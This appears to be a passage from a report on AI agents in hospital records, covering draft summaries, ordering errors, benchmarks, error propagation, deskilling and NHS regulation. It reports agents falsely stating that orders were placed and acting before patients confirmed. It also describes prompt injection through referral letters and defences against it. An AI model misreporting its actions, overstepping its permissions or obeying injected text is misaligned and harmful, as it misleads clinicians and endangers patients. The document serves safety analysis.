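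For the last group, the closest to Reid's case, the doctor would have to read two-thirds of the source. At the reading speed assumed above, 236 sentences take about 15 minutes, as long as it takes to write one of Liang's quicker summaries from scratch. About 19% of the flagged sentences in these records repeated something already flagged, because doctors had copied text from one note to the next, so removing duplicates would help a little. A hospital could also accept a higher limit so that doctors read less. Bedi and colleagues suggest a lower limit for discharge medicines, where a missed error is serious.

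The flags brought more omissions to the reviewers' attention. In the experiment with three clinicians, either the clinician or CARE marked 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians working alone, and reviews took no longer. But this measure includes flags that the clinician ignored. With CARE, the clinicians themselves marked 60.3% of the omissions, an improvement that could be due to chance. An automated check of the edited summaries found that omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the flags, and the clinicians edited hallucinated sentences about as often when CARE had flagged them as when it hadn't.

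## When the agent can change the record or place orders

A doctor who reads an agent's draft may miss an error, but she has a chance to catch it before it affects anyone. She loses that chance if the agent has write access, because it can order a test, change a medicines chart or send a message seconds after making a mistake. The first person to notice may be a nurse who is about to give an injection.

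### Five ways to get one blood test wrong

At 08:10 the day team finds that David Cole's potassium is 6.8 and treats him. The level can rise again as the treatment wears off, so the consultant tells the ward's agent to order another test for 10:15. The agent has to find Cole's record, read his latest result and any existing orders, send the new order to the EHR and report back.

| What goes wrong | What follows |
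|---|---|
| Wrong patient: the agent opens the record of Daniel Cole, in another bed | A nurse takes blood from Daniel, and nobody retests David |
| Old data: it reads the 19:00 potassium of 4.8 | It decides that David doesn't need another test |
| Duplicate: it sends the order twice | David gives blood twice |
| Partial completion: it orders the test but leaves out the time | The sample waits for the next routine collection |
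| False report: the EHR rejects the order, but the agent writes "Repeat potassium ordered" | There is no test, and nobody thinks to order one |

If the agent picks the wrong patient, everything it does next will be based on the wrong record. It will read that patient's results and existing orders, which will be consistent with each other. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns of this and cites evidence that clinical agents can get a patient's identity wrong without the answer showing it. Doctors also click on the wrong name, but one who has just treated a man for a potassium of 6.8 would probably be surprised to see a normal result on his chart.

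An agent can also make the right decision without checking the data. In Ghafouri's simulated tasks, the standard grader accepted 587 unaltered runs by two open-weight models. In nine of them, the agent correctly placed no order but never fetched the laboratory result that would justify this. An agent that skipped the same step in Cole's case and placed no order would leave him without his test.

Even strong models often complete only part of a task. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) compared the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on long clinical tasks. When these models failed to carry out an action, the main reason was that they had written the correct action in their note but never created the order. A doctor who read the note would assume that the order had been placed.

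False reports are probably the most dangerous of the five, because they stop other people from doing the job. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that deal directly with patients, found that one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, tended either to carry out a task correctly or to falsely report that it was done. Ghafouri's rule-based checker flagged 25% of 1,260 agent runs, and actions that the agent reported but never submitted were among the most common problems. The checker, which compares the claim with the orders actually sent, caught all 60 of the false reports she planted, while LLM judges with access to the full record caught 80%. A hospital could therefore leave the word "ordered" to ordinary software, which would write it only after finding the order.

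### When the EHR doesn't reply

Duplicate orders often start with a technical fault. The agent sends Cole's order, the connection times out, and the agent can't tell whether the EHR saved it.

| What happened to the first order | If the agent sends it again | If the agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The EHR saved it | Two orders | One order |
| The EHR didn't save it | One order | No order |

The error message is the same in both rows, so medical knowledge won't help the agent choose. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation in a simulated EHR. In 60 cases where the EHR had saved the first order, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, created 51 duplicates when the system automatically retried after an error and five when it did not.

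With MedGuard, a software layer between the agent and the EHR, the agent created no duplicate orders. MedGuard lists any matching orders before the agent places one, and checks again if the request times out. If it finds exactly one new order, it treats the first attempt as successful. If it finds none, it sends the order once more, and if it finds several, it leaves the matter unresolved.

This works only if a saved order appears at once and nobody else is ordering the same thing. When the researchers briefly hid the saved order, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 cases. When another user added an identical order, one of the four, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded in 60 of 120 cases. The second condition often fails on wards, where a worried nurse may well order Cole's potassium test in the same minute as the agent. He would then have an unnecessary second blood test, and a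 drug dose duplicated in the same way could kill him.

Zhan and colleagues also simulated outdated results, data from the wrong patient and other faults. In nine set-ups using small open models, these faults made unprotected agents fail 32 to 68% of the time on tasks they could otherwise do. MedGuard raised success on those tasks in every set-up, by 14 to 47 percentage points.

MedGuard didn't always make the agents safer. In 202 tests that required a change to the record, the number of runs with a forbidden change fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama. On a further set of tasks, MedGuard eliminated all 12 of Qwen3.5's forbidden changes, but the model's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Successes probably fell because MedGuard had replaced the EHR's detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent kept repeating invalid requests without learning what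 was wrong with them.

### Sound parts, unsafe sequence

Each of these faults occurs at one identifiable point, but an agent can also cause harm when every component works as its developers intended. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented patient who reports a new symptom after an operation.

| Step | What the agent does | What is wrong |
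|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the patient's kidney results | They are 105 minutes old, and the example sets a limit of 60 |
| 2 | Classifies the symptom as routine discomfort | The same symptom in different words gets a different classification |
| 3 | Drafts advice to adjust a medicine | It doesn't alert the clinical staff |
| 4 | Logs the episode as resolved | The log doesn't show which results the advice relied on |
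| 5 | Creates a low-priority task for the nurses | The task misses the shift handover |

Each part can pass its own tests, because the search returns a properly formed record, the classifier meets its accuracy target and the message reads well. But the patient still receives advice about a medicine, based on old results, for a symptom that no clinician has assessed. Checking the age of the results would have stopped the sequence at step 1, before the dangerous advice at step 3.

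Mirto and colleagues chose the 60-minute limit only as an example, and it wouldn't suit most wards. Many inpatients have blood tests once a day or less, so the rule would block most decisions about their medicines. A more sensible rule would check whether anything relevant has happened since the sample was taken. Cole's potassium result from 19:00 wasn't recent enough, though it might have been for a stable patient.

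Few researchers have studied whether an agent's behaviour and information remain valid over time. Of the 262 papers on testing agents that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, only 14 were mainly about this problem.

### How well agents do in simulated records

*MedAgentBench* (2025) is the standard test of agents in an EHR (not to be confused with MedAgentBrief, the discharge-summary tool). Physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories and include looking up a result, recording vital signs and ordering a test or referral. The agent has eight rounds to finish each task.

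Scores have risen quickly. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that models in the original study completed between 4% and 70% of the tasks. In a later paper on the benchmark's second version, GPT-4.1 scored 91%, or 98% with an added memory. *Cura 1T* (2026) presents a medical model that scored 94.0% in July 2026, against 93.7% for the best general-purpose rival. Both figures come from the developer, and the model's training included synthetic examples of the same kinds of write operations the benchmark tests.

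An agent can score well overall and still do poorly on writes, the tasks that require a change to the record. Zhan and colleagues count only 67 writes among the 300 tasks, so an agent that failed every one of them could still score 78%. A score of 94% leaves 18 failures. If all 18 were writes, the agent would have failed more than a quarter of its writes. That is an extreme case, but *Cura 1T* does identify writes as the main weakness of its model before the extra training. Ghafouri notes that only three of the original tasks require a medication order.

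PhysicianBench is much harder. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice, and they take 27 tool calls on average. The agent has to find the relevant data, interpret it, place any orders and write a note.

| Tasks | Agent | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Short lookups and single orders | Best model in the original 2025 study | 70% |
| Short lookups and single orders | Best model in the July 2026 comparison | 94% |
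| Long consultations, one attempt | GPT-5.5 | 46% |
| Long consultations, success in all three attempts | GPT-5.5 | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came second on the long tasks, with 32%, and the best open model scored 19%. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. The tasks are hard partly because they are long. Each has an average of 6.7 checkpoints, and the agent must pass all of them. If it had an 89% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would complete only about 46% of the tasks.

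The original MedAgentBench checks by fixed rules whether an order would have been correct, but never carries it out. Its software sends only requests to read data, so an order can't time out or arrive twice. PhysicianBench does place the orders, but each task runs in its own copy of the record, which the software then discards. Nobody else changes the chart while the agent is working, and no laboratory reports that a sample has clotted. PhysicianBench also leaves out discharge summaries and other inpatient work. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) lists a newer test, ClinEnv, that simulates an inpatient record and should be closer to ward conditions.

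None of these studies documents an agent with write access harming a patient on a real ward. This is weak reassurance, because the studies weren't designed to find such incidents. Hospitals' own incident reports would be a better place to search.

### Text that an agent takes as a command

An attacker may also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means putting text into the data a system reads in order to change its output. Wards take in a lot of text from outside, including referral letters, scanned documents and messages from patients. A language model receives this text in much the same form as its instructions and doesn't always distinguish between them. In a draft-only system, the attack produces a bad draft that a clinician may catch, but if the agent has write access, the attack could produce an order.

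If a forged letter claims that Cole is allergic to a drug, his doctor may believe it as readily as an agent would. But she doesn't ordinarily treat a sentence in a letter as a command that overrides the consultant. She considers who is asking and whether the request makes sense for this patient. Developers can't copy her judgement by making the agent ignore every instruction in the record, because clinical letters contain many legitimate ones, such as "Please repeat kidney function in one week" in a discharge summary.

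One defence is to screen the record before the agent reads it. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) compares several defences against text injected into patient records, including two detectors. If either detector flags a record, the system gives no answer. This is safer than following injected instructions, but a false alarm over a harmless letter would leave a patient without an overnight brief, so staff would need to know why it was missing. Tests of these defences should also measure harm, because an attack can succeed without endangering anyone. *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases, counts how often an attack leads to a serious clinical error.

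Another defence is to put fixed rules between the agent and the EHR. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested such rules on MedAgentBench, including 50 tasks designed to manipulate the agent into breaking a safety policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that agents broke the policy in 78% of runs on these tasks with the ordinary tools, 62% with more tightly defined tools, and none with the rules in place.

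The study counted only violations of the 23 rules that the software enforced, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. The manipulation was also in the tasks themselves, so the result doesn't show how often text in a letter would redirect an agent. Fixed rules still have an advantage, because nothing written in a letter can change them. However, they can't stop an order that is permitted but wrong. If a forged letter led the agent to cancel Cole's repeat test, the cancellation could satisfy every rule about identity, format and permission.

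### Permissions, confirmation and undoing the damage

Agents can exceed their task even when no one is attacking them. A common fault in the *PatientAgentBench* tests, especially among weaker agents, was carrying out an action before the patient had confirmed it. Hospitals therefore need limits that still apply when an agent doesn't follow its instructions.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. Zhan and colleagues gave agents a checklist for verifying the patient, the data and the outcome of each write. They also tested MedGuard, which carries out checks of this kind in software. Under simulated faults, Qwen3.5's success rate was 54% with neither, 51% with the checklist and 72% with MedGuard. The corresponding rates were 49, 60 and 79% for Ministral and 70, 69 and 92% for GPT-OSS. For a fourth model, Llama, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

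The harder an action is for staff to undo, the stricter the limits on the agent should be. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends letting agents carry out low-risk, read-only steps with little checking and requiring more verification or human approval for irreversible ones. On Cole's ward, that might mean the following.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read results | Nothing to undo | Only for the patient named in the task |
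| Order a blood test | Until a nurse takes the sample | Software checks the patient and looks for duplicates |
| Prescribe a drug | Until a nurse gives the dose | A clinician approves each prescription |
| Send a discharge summary | Not once the GP has acted on it | A clinician reads and signs it |

Mondl and colleagues, who work for the company Sondera, used language models to turn a written safety policy into rules that ordinary software can enforce. Under these rules, the agent must restate the patient's identity before writing, get confirmation, stop after a tool error and not repeat a write that may already have succeeded. If the rule-checking software fails, the action is blocked.

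They then applied the rules to recordings of earlier agent runs. The new rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to write and had passed the 23 earlier rules. This shows that the rules cover much more of the policy, but they didn't measure whether an agent could still do useful work under them. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often. Their rule language also checks each request separately, which makes it harder to enforce a sequence, such as checking the potassium before ordering a replacement dose.

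Similarly, a doctor who has to approve 40 harmless blood tests in a morning will soon approve the next one without reading it. It would be better to ask her to confirm only prescriptions and other actions that are hard to undo. The confirmation request should also show Cole's full name, date of birth, latest potassium and existing orders. The EHR should supply these directly, because if the agent wrote the request itself, it could repeat the mistake that led to the wrong order.

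When a wrong order gets through, staff need a log of what the agent read, what it sent and what the EHR returned. The agent's own account isn't enough, because it may list a test that was never ordered. If someone notices at noon that the agent confused the two Coles at 08:10, the hospital has to find everything the agent did for either man, cancel the orders that are still pending and correct both records. Software can do much of this from a good log, but somebody still has to take David's blood, which will be nearly two hours late.

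## How errors spread, and what happens when staff depend on the system

A wrong sentence in a patient's record is harder to correct than a wrong order, which staff can cancel. Other people and software may have copied the sentence before anyone notices the mistake.

### How a guess becomes a diagnosis

Doctors prescribe ramipril for both high blood pressure and heart failure. Suppose the agent drafting Ellen Marsh's ward-round note sees the drug, guesses why she was taking it and writes "ramipril, started for heart failure, now stopped". Marsh has never had heart failure. The junior doctor checks that the ramipril is stopped, which is what the consultant cared about, and accepts the note.

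| Who or what copies it | What the record now says | What a reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor, into the next day's note | "Background: heart failure" | That the idea came from a tablet |
| The discharge agent | "Diagnoses: pneumonia, heart failure" | That no doctor made the diagnosis |
| Hospital coding staff | A standard code for heart failure | The sentence itself |
| The GP's practice | Heart failure on the list of long-term conditions | Which hospital note it came from |
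| Another agent, six months later | "Known heart failure", with links to four sources | That all four come from one guess |

If Marsh comes back breathless with another pneumonia, her doctors may treat her heart first. The four links all lead to real entries that agree with each other.

Correcting the first note doesn't correct the others that repeat its error. The hospital can quickly amend its own record, but the GP keeps a separate one, so somebody has to tell the practice that the discharge letter was wrong.

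Doctors' mistaken diagnoses spread in the same way, with or without copied text. But a busy doctor rarely reads back through years of notes, so an old mistake often has little effect. An agent that searches the whole record will find it every time. The same thoroughness could save a patient whose record mentions bleomycin only once, in a line from long ago.

### When agents read what agents wrote

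*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this on 300 hospital stays from an American database that predates language models. One model rewrote a passage in a patient's notes, then added, as a possibility, a diagnosis that was absent from the record. A second model wrote an account of the stay from each version. The researchers counted how often the diagnosis appeared only in the account based on the altered notes.

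For the main model, Gemma-4-26B, this happened in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for diagnoses that often accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that rarely do. The two models whose summaries had scored highest for accuracy carried over the most diagnoses, so buying a better model may not reduce the problem.

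The models had instructions to write only from the notes and to keep any doubt as the notes expressed it, and they almost always followed them. They turned the possible diagnosis into a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of cases. But a faithful summary of a record also includes anything in the record that shouldn't be there.

Ordinary quality scores differed detectably in only two of 70 comparisons between accounts of altered and unaltered notes, and both differences were small.

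The percentages somewhat overstate the danger, because a clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician expected five of those to cause unnecessary tests or a change in care. No doctors read the altered notes for comparison, so the study can't show whether doctors would have repeated fewer of the diagnoses.

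Liu and colleagues also added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the record. When these made up half the text, the next model's account scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when the same amount of copied human text was added instead. That is about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Having an AI reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the effect came from the summaries' content, not their style. With the summaries in the record, the accounts were longer and included more claims that the patient's own doctor had left out, though few more that contradicted the doctor.

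A hospital could hide old briefs from the agent and make it read the original entries. That works for overnight briefs, which nobody signs, but not for ward-round notes and discharge summaries, because the agent's draft becomes the original entry once a doctor accepts it. For these, the EHR would have to label each sentence that came from an agent and keep the label after a doctor signed the note.

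Labels would also help developers who train new models on hospital records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model on real radiology reports, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation trained on artificial text, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. This is a worst case, since only the first model was trained on human writing and the tests relied partly on GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019. Mixing in real records and filtering the artificial ones for quality preserved much more of the variety, but developers need to know which records are real to do this.

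### The man who didn't have diabetes

The best-documented case of a false AI entry spreading comes from general practice, not a hospital ward. Nolan (2025) reported it for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, after reviewing the patient's records.

A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He had never had diabetes and assumed the letter was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked about his diabetes. He said he didn't have it, and they looked through his notes together.

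They found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps GP practices process incoming documents. The summary dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and didn't mention tonsillitis. It also recorded type 2 diabetes, diagnosed late the previous year, and a list of medicines with doses. It listed its source as a document from "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road, Health City.

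Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, called it "a one-off case of human error". He said a member of staff who summarises documents noticed the mistakes and began correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version. He added that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it. Anima Health didn't answer Fortune's questions, so it is unclear why the tool produced the text. The address looks like a placeholder from a sample document, which might mean the software never summarised this man's letter.

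Noble's explanation is accurate, but it covers only the second of two failures, which was that the correction was not saved. The first was that the system produced an inaccurate summary. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The review caught the error, so a study that measured only whether reviewers notice mistakes would have counted this case as a success.

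The false diabetes diagnosis probably came to light because the patient received a letter inviting him to an appointment. Fortune presumes that the invitation resulted from the summary, which seems very likely. He had no such sign of the false angina diagnosis, so if that had been the tool's only error, it could have stayed in his record until he next had chest pain.

It also helped that he was young, well and sure of his own history. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, has since warned that errors by AI scribes may persist in records if patients don't catch them. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the cases Healthwatch collected. One patient was told of demyelination, a kind of nerve damage, after a scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result. Another note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which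 the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A patient would probably question the Prozac, but few could question the demyelination, and someone with dementia on a busy ward might not question either. The reported cases don't show how common such errors are, because nobody has counted the notes that were right.

### Ten wards and one system

Errors can also reach many patients without anyone copying them, if every ward uses the same software. Suppose a hospital has ten wards and the overnight briefs on each are seriously wrong on 5% of days. If the wards fail independently, the chance that exactly five fail on the same day is

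252 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.00006,

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five wards out of ten. Adding the much smaller chances of six or more gives about 6 in 100,000. If all ten wards depend on one system that fails on 5% of days, the chance is 5 in 100.

| | Wards fail independently | All wards share one system |
|---|---|---|
| Average ward failures per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days a year when at least one ward fails | 146 | 18 |
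| Days a year when at least three fail | 4 | 18 |
| Days when at least five fail | One in about 43 years | 18 a year |

The average is the same in both columns, and the hospital has many more days without trouble under the shared system. But a hospital can cope with one bad ward by sending a spare doctor or pharmacist, which it can't do for ten wards at once. Staff also lose an easy way to notice the fault, since strange briefs on one ward look normal when every other ward has them too.

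Real wards fall somewhere between the two columns. Human failures also cluster, for instance when flu goes round the staff, and a fault in a shared model may affect only patients with a certain kind of note.

### Updates, templates and slow drift

A shared failure can start with a change outside the model. Suppose the hospital redesigns its ward-round template on Monday night and moves stopped medicines from the free text into a separate field. The discharge agent reads only the free text, so from Tuesday its drafts omit all stopped medicines.

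If the ten wards discharge 50 patients a day and 20 of them have had a medicine stopped, the agent leaves out 20 important facts a day, or 80 by Friday evening. Doctors who forgot one such fact in 20 would have left out one a day. Each doctor sees only a few drafts, all of which read well. Joan Reid's doctor might add the apixaban by hand and think no more about it.

Counting the drafts that mention a stopped medicine would reveal the fault, because their share would fall from 40% to zero in one day. A hospital can also keep a set of old cases and rerun them before each change, including changes to its own templates. This test is better at catching faults that affect every draft than rare ones. If an update damages one draft in 50, a test on 30 cases has a 55% chance of missing it. Introducing the change on one ward first would limit the harm from whatever the test missed. Where the supplier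 controls the model, as in Groningen, the hospital needs to know about an update beforehand to do any of this.

Performance can also change without an update. Mirto and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory accumulates and the work around it changes. Hospitals may not notice such changes. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model already in use, which found a weakness that routine use hadn't revealed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would have ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

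Long before AI, a single error could affect many patients in a hospital. A wrong dose in a guideline can reach every ward that follows it, and a wrong default in an EHR order form will appear for every patient until somebody changes it. The order form error is very similar to an AI error, because it spreads as fast and users have as little reason to doubt it.

The main difference is that a model's errors are harder to trace to their cause. A pharmacist can open the guideline or the form, find the wrong line, correct it and look up everyone who received that dose. A faulty model has no such line to check, and it may leave out Reid's apixaban, get Marsh's ramipril right and word every draft differently, so staff have to compare many drafts with the records to work out what the affected patients have in common. Not all doctors follow a guideline, which limits the damage from a bad one, but the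 model writes every draft whether or not a particular doctor trusts it.

### The morning the agent is down

There is little evidence on outages of ward agents, so their likely effects have to be inferred from how wards organise the work. If the agent stops but the EHR still works, doctors can read the notes themselves. In the Duke trial, staff took 3.7 minutes longer per case without Scout. At that rate, 24 patients would take an extra 89 minutes. Those cases were harder than most overnight reviews, but even half the extra time would be hard to fit in before a nine o'clock round.

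The delay is worse if the hospital has used the time saved to give each doctor more patients. A team that managed 24 patients without an agent may now have 30, and nobody has planned for them to read 30 sets of notes.

A partial outage is more dangerous than a complete one. If the agent can still read notes but has lost its connection to the laboratory, David Cole's brief will omit his potassium result but look normal. A failed alert system is just as hard to notice, because staff also see no alerts on a quiet night. The software should show when it last received data from each source and leave a visible gap when a source is missing.

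NEWS2 makes a good fallback because a nurse can work it out with a printed card, which isn't possible with a language model's risk estimate. A hospital could also switch the agent off on one ward for a planned morning every month or two. The round would run late, but staff would keep in practice, and managers would learn how long the work takes without the agent.

### Does skill decline?

The most widely reported evidence that doctors get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can watch the camera image and draw a box around possible growths. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. According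 to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be influenced. The larger fall in those centres could also be partly due to chance, because a centre whose first rate was high by luck would tend to fall back anyway.

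Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called the study the first with real-world data that might indicate a loss of skill from AI in colonoscopy. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against blaming AI alone, since other factors might have influenced the findings. According to a release on the science news site Scimex, the researchers also stressed the limits of an observational study.

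A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

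| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the last figure was measured | While doctors still used AI for other patients | After the hospital removed AI | After the hospital removed AI |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases, but there could still have been a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval (not adjusted for differences between patients) extends to odds 24% lower, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few examinations in the last phase.

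Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, with doctors' skill declining while they use the software and recovering after they stop. This would reassure a hospital only a little, because when a ward agent goes down, staff suddenly have to work without a tool they used the day before, as the Polish doctors did, and they don't have months to recover their skill.

It is unclear how far this applies to ward work. Spotting a polyp is a visual task that takes seconds, and the software adds to what the doctor sees. Reviewing a record means finding facts, judging which matter and connecting them, and a discharge agent does all three before the doctor begins. Ward doctors could lose more skill than endoscopists because they practise less of the task, or they could lose less because they still examine patients and make decisions all day. Endoscopists have a detection rate that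 shows when they are getting worse, but ward doctors have no similar measure for facts missed in a chart, so a decline of the same size would probably go unnoticed.

### What a junior doctor learns from the paperwork

Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. A junior doctor who writes Reid's summary from scratch has to ask why the apixaban was stopped, whether it should restart and who will decide. She learns to weigh the risk of bleeding from the ulcer against the risk of stroke without the drug. If she edits a finished draft, she can sign it without asking any of these questions.

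Trainees learn very little from some of the work, such as copying blood results from one screen to another, and a good draft might show them what a clear summary looks like. Early use of AI may help trainees, at least in colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in later examinations by doctors who had trained with the software, although the study compared only six doctors. There appears to be no comparable study of trainees who learn to read charts or write summaries with an agent.

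The question matters for safety because reviewers have to catch what the drafts leave out. A doctor needs to know what Reid's summary should contain to notice that her biopsy is missing, and doctors have mostly learned that by writing summaries. The reviewers in today's studies trained before AI drafts were common, so later reviewers may catch fewer omissions even if the drafts are no worse. Trainees could write some summaries themselves before seeing the agent's version and then compare the two. This would take longer than editing but would teach them where they and the agent tend to make mistakes.

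### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of these systems make a strong case that paperwork harms patients too, because it takes doctors and nurses away from them. Ten more minutes with Cole during the night might do more for him than any brief, and a doctor who isn't typing at the bedside may notice that Price is confused.

The measurements are much weaker than the argument. Eric Poon, Duke's chief health information officer, says that an AI scribe saves him two hours on clinic days, and that he hadn't realised how much of his attention note-taking had consumed (HIStalk, *Healthcare AI News 7/2/25*, 2025). He is one doctor, he works for the organisation that introduced the tool, and he is describing clinics rather than wards. The physicians in the Stanford discharge pilot saved at most 2.9 minutes per summary.

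Neither figure shows how the time saved was used. A doctor may spend it with patients, take on more patients or go home on time, which also has value because tired doctors make more mistakes. A hospital could record how long staff spend at the bedside and how many patients each of them looks after, before and after introducing the agent. If staff look after more patients but spend no more time at the bedside, the time has gone into a heavier workload, and the team will have less slack when the agent is down.

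## Who answers for an error, and what the rules require

Suppose Joan Reid's doctor signs the summary that restarts apixaban in two months instead of two weeks, and Reid has a stroke in the fifth week. The doctor approved the sentence, the hospital provided the software, and the manufacturer built a system that misread "2/52", shorthand for two weeks. British rules give the doctor a clear duty to check the draft. The manufacturer's duties under those rules depend on whether the software is legally a medical device, and a tool that only drafts summaries may not be one.

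### The NHS's own discharge tool

Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, developed the AI-Assisted Discharge Summary tool with NHS England. It uses large language models to draft parts of the summary from the patient's record, and a clinician reviews, edits and signs the text. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that the trust has used it since August 2025. By late April 2026 it was also live at Central and North West London, a second trust, and EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that NHS England is its manufacturer.

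The designers left some of the riskiest text to clinicians. According to the minutes of an NHS England advisory group, *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), they still write the explanation of medicine changes, the record of what staff told the patient, and the advice on when to seek help. The tool therefore wouldn't have written Reid's restart date, but its account of her ulcer could still contradict the date her doctor typed.

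EMJ describes the tool as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. The Anima tool that recorded a false diabetes diagnosis was also in a low-risk category, and Fortune gives bandages and examination lights as examples of that category. Manufacturers need a certificate from an outside body only for devices in Class IIa and above. According to the April 2026 minutes, NHS England's own regulatory team confirmed the tool's classification in January 2025, and there were discussions with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator. But in September 2025 the project team told the group that talks with the MHRA about classification were still going on, according to NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025). It is therefore unclear how far the MHRA had agreed to the classification when doctors began using the tool.

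Trust representatives told the April meeting that audits after discharge had found no clinical safety issues, that a performance study had shown significantly better summaries, and that doctors saved 30 to 40% of their time. Neither the performance study nor a safety case appears to have been published, so outsiders can't tell how many summaries the auditors read or what they counted as a safety issue. The London study of 1,294 hospital stays tested a different tool, so it doesn't show whether this one is safe. According to the April minutes, NHS England couldn't finalise the data protection assessment until the tool reached its pilot stage, even though it had apparently been in use for eight months.

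### Objections from doctors' organisations

At the September 2025 meeting, a GP objected to the Class I status, and members gave examples of omissions that could harm patients later. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, had just adopted a policy that AI-generated records should be clearly identifiable, that patients should give explicit consent, and that incidents should have a Yellow Card identifier. Yellow Card is the MHRA's scheme for reporting harm from medicines and devices. The project team replied that the tool supported clinical judgement, that several validation steps reduced the risk of losing information, and that it was exploring ways to document the AI's involvement.

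In March 2026 the Royal College of General Practitioners asked for an independent evaluation before any wider rollout, to be published in full and carried out partly in high-pressure settings. It wants proof that the tool is at least as safe and effective as the current process. That standard is fair and perhaps not very hard to meet, since many of the doctors' own summaries in the London study needed more than minor changes. Digital Health News asked the trust and NHS England for comment but printed no reply from either.

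The BMA went further in April and asked how a general-purpose language model could be suitable for clinical documents. The trust's team answered that clinicians had led the design and testing, that the tool did administrative drafting, and that doctors remained fully accountable. Holding doctors accountable determines who is blamed for a bad summary but doesn't change how often the model writes one. The trust would answer the BMA better by publishing the performance study.

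A representative of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, supported the tool because clinicians might otherwise use AI outside any NHS controls. If doctors are pasting notes into public chatbots, an approved tool is clearly safer, but that is no reason to keep its evaluation private. Staff will also have Microsoft Copilot, which NHS England expects clinicians to use to draft letters.

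The office of the National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of patient data, worried that clinicians would check less carefully as they got used to the tool. NHS England plans to audit samples and add controls where review times or editing patterns look unsafe. A 20-second review of a ten-day stay is a warning sign, but many edits don't show that a review was careful.

### What a signature can and can't do

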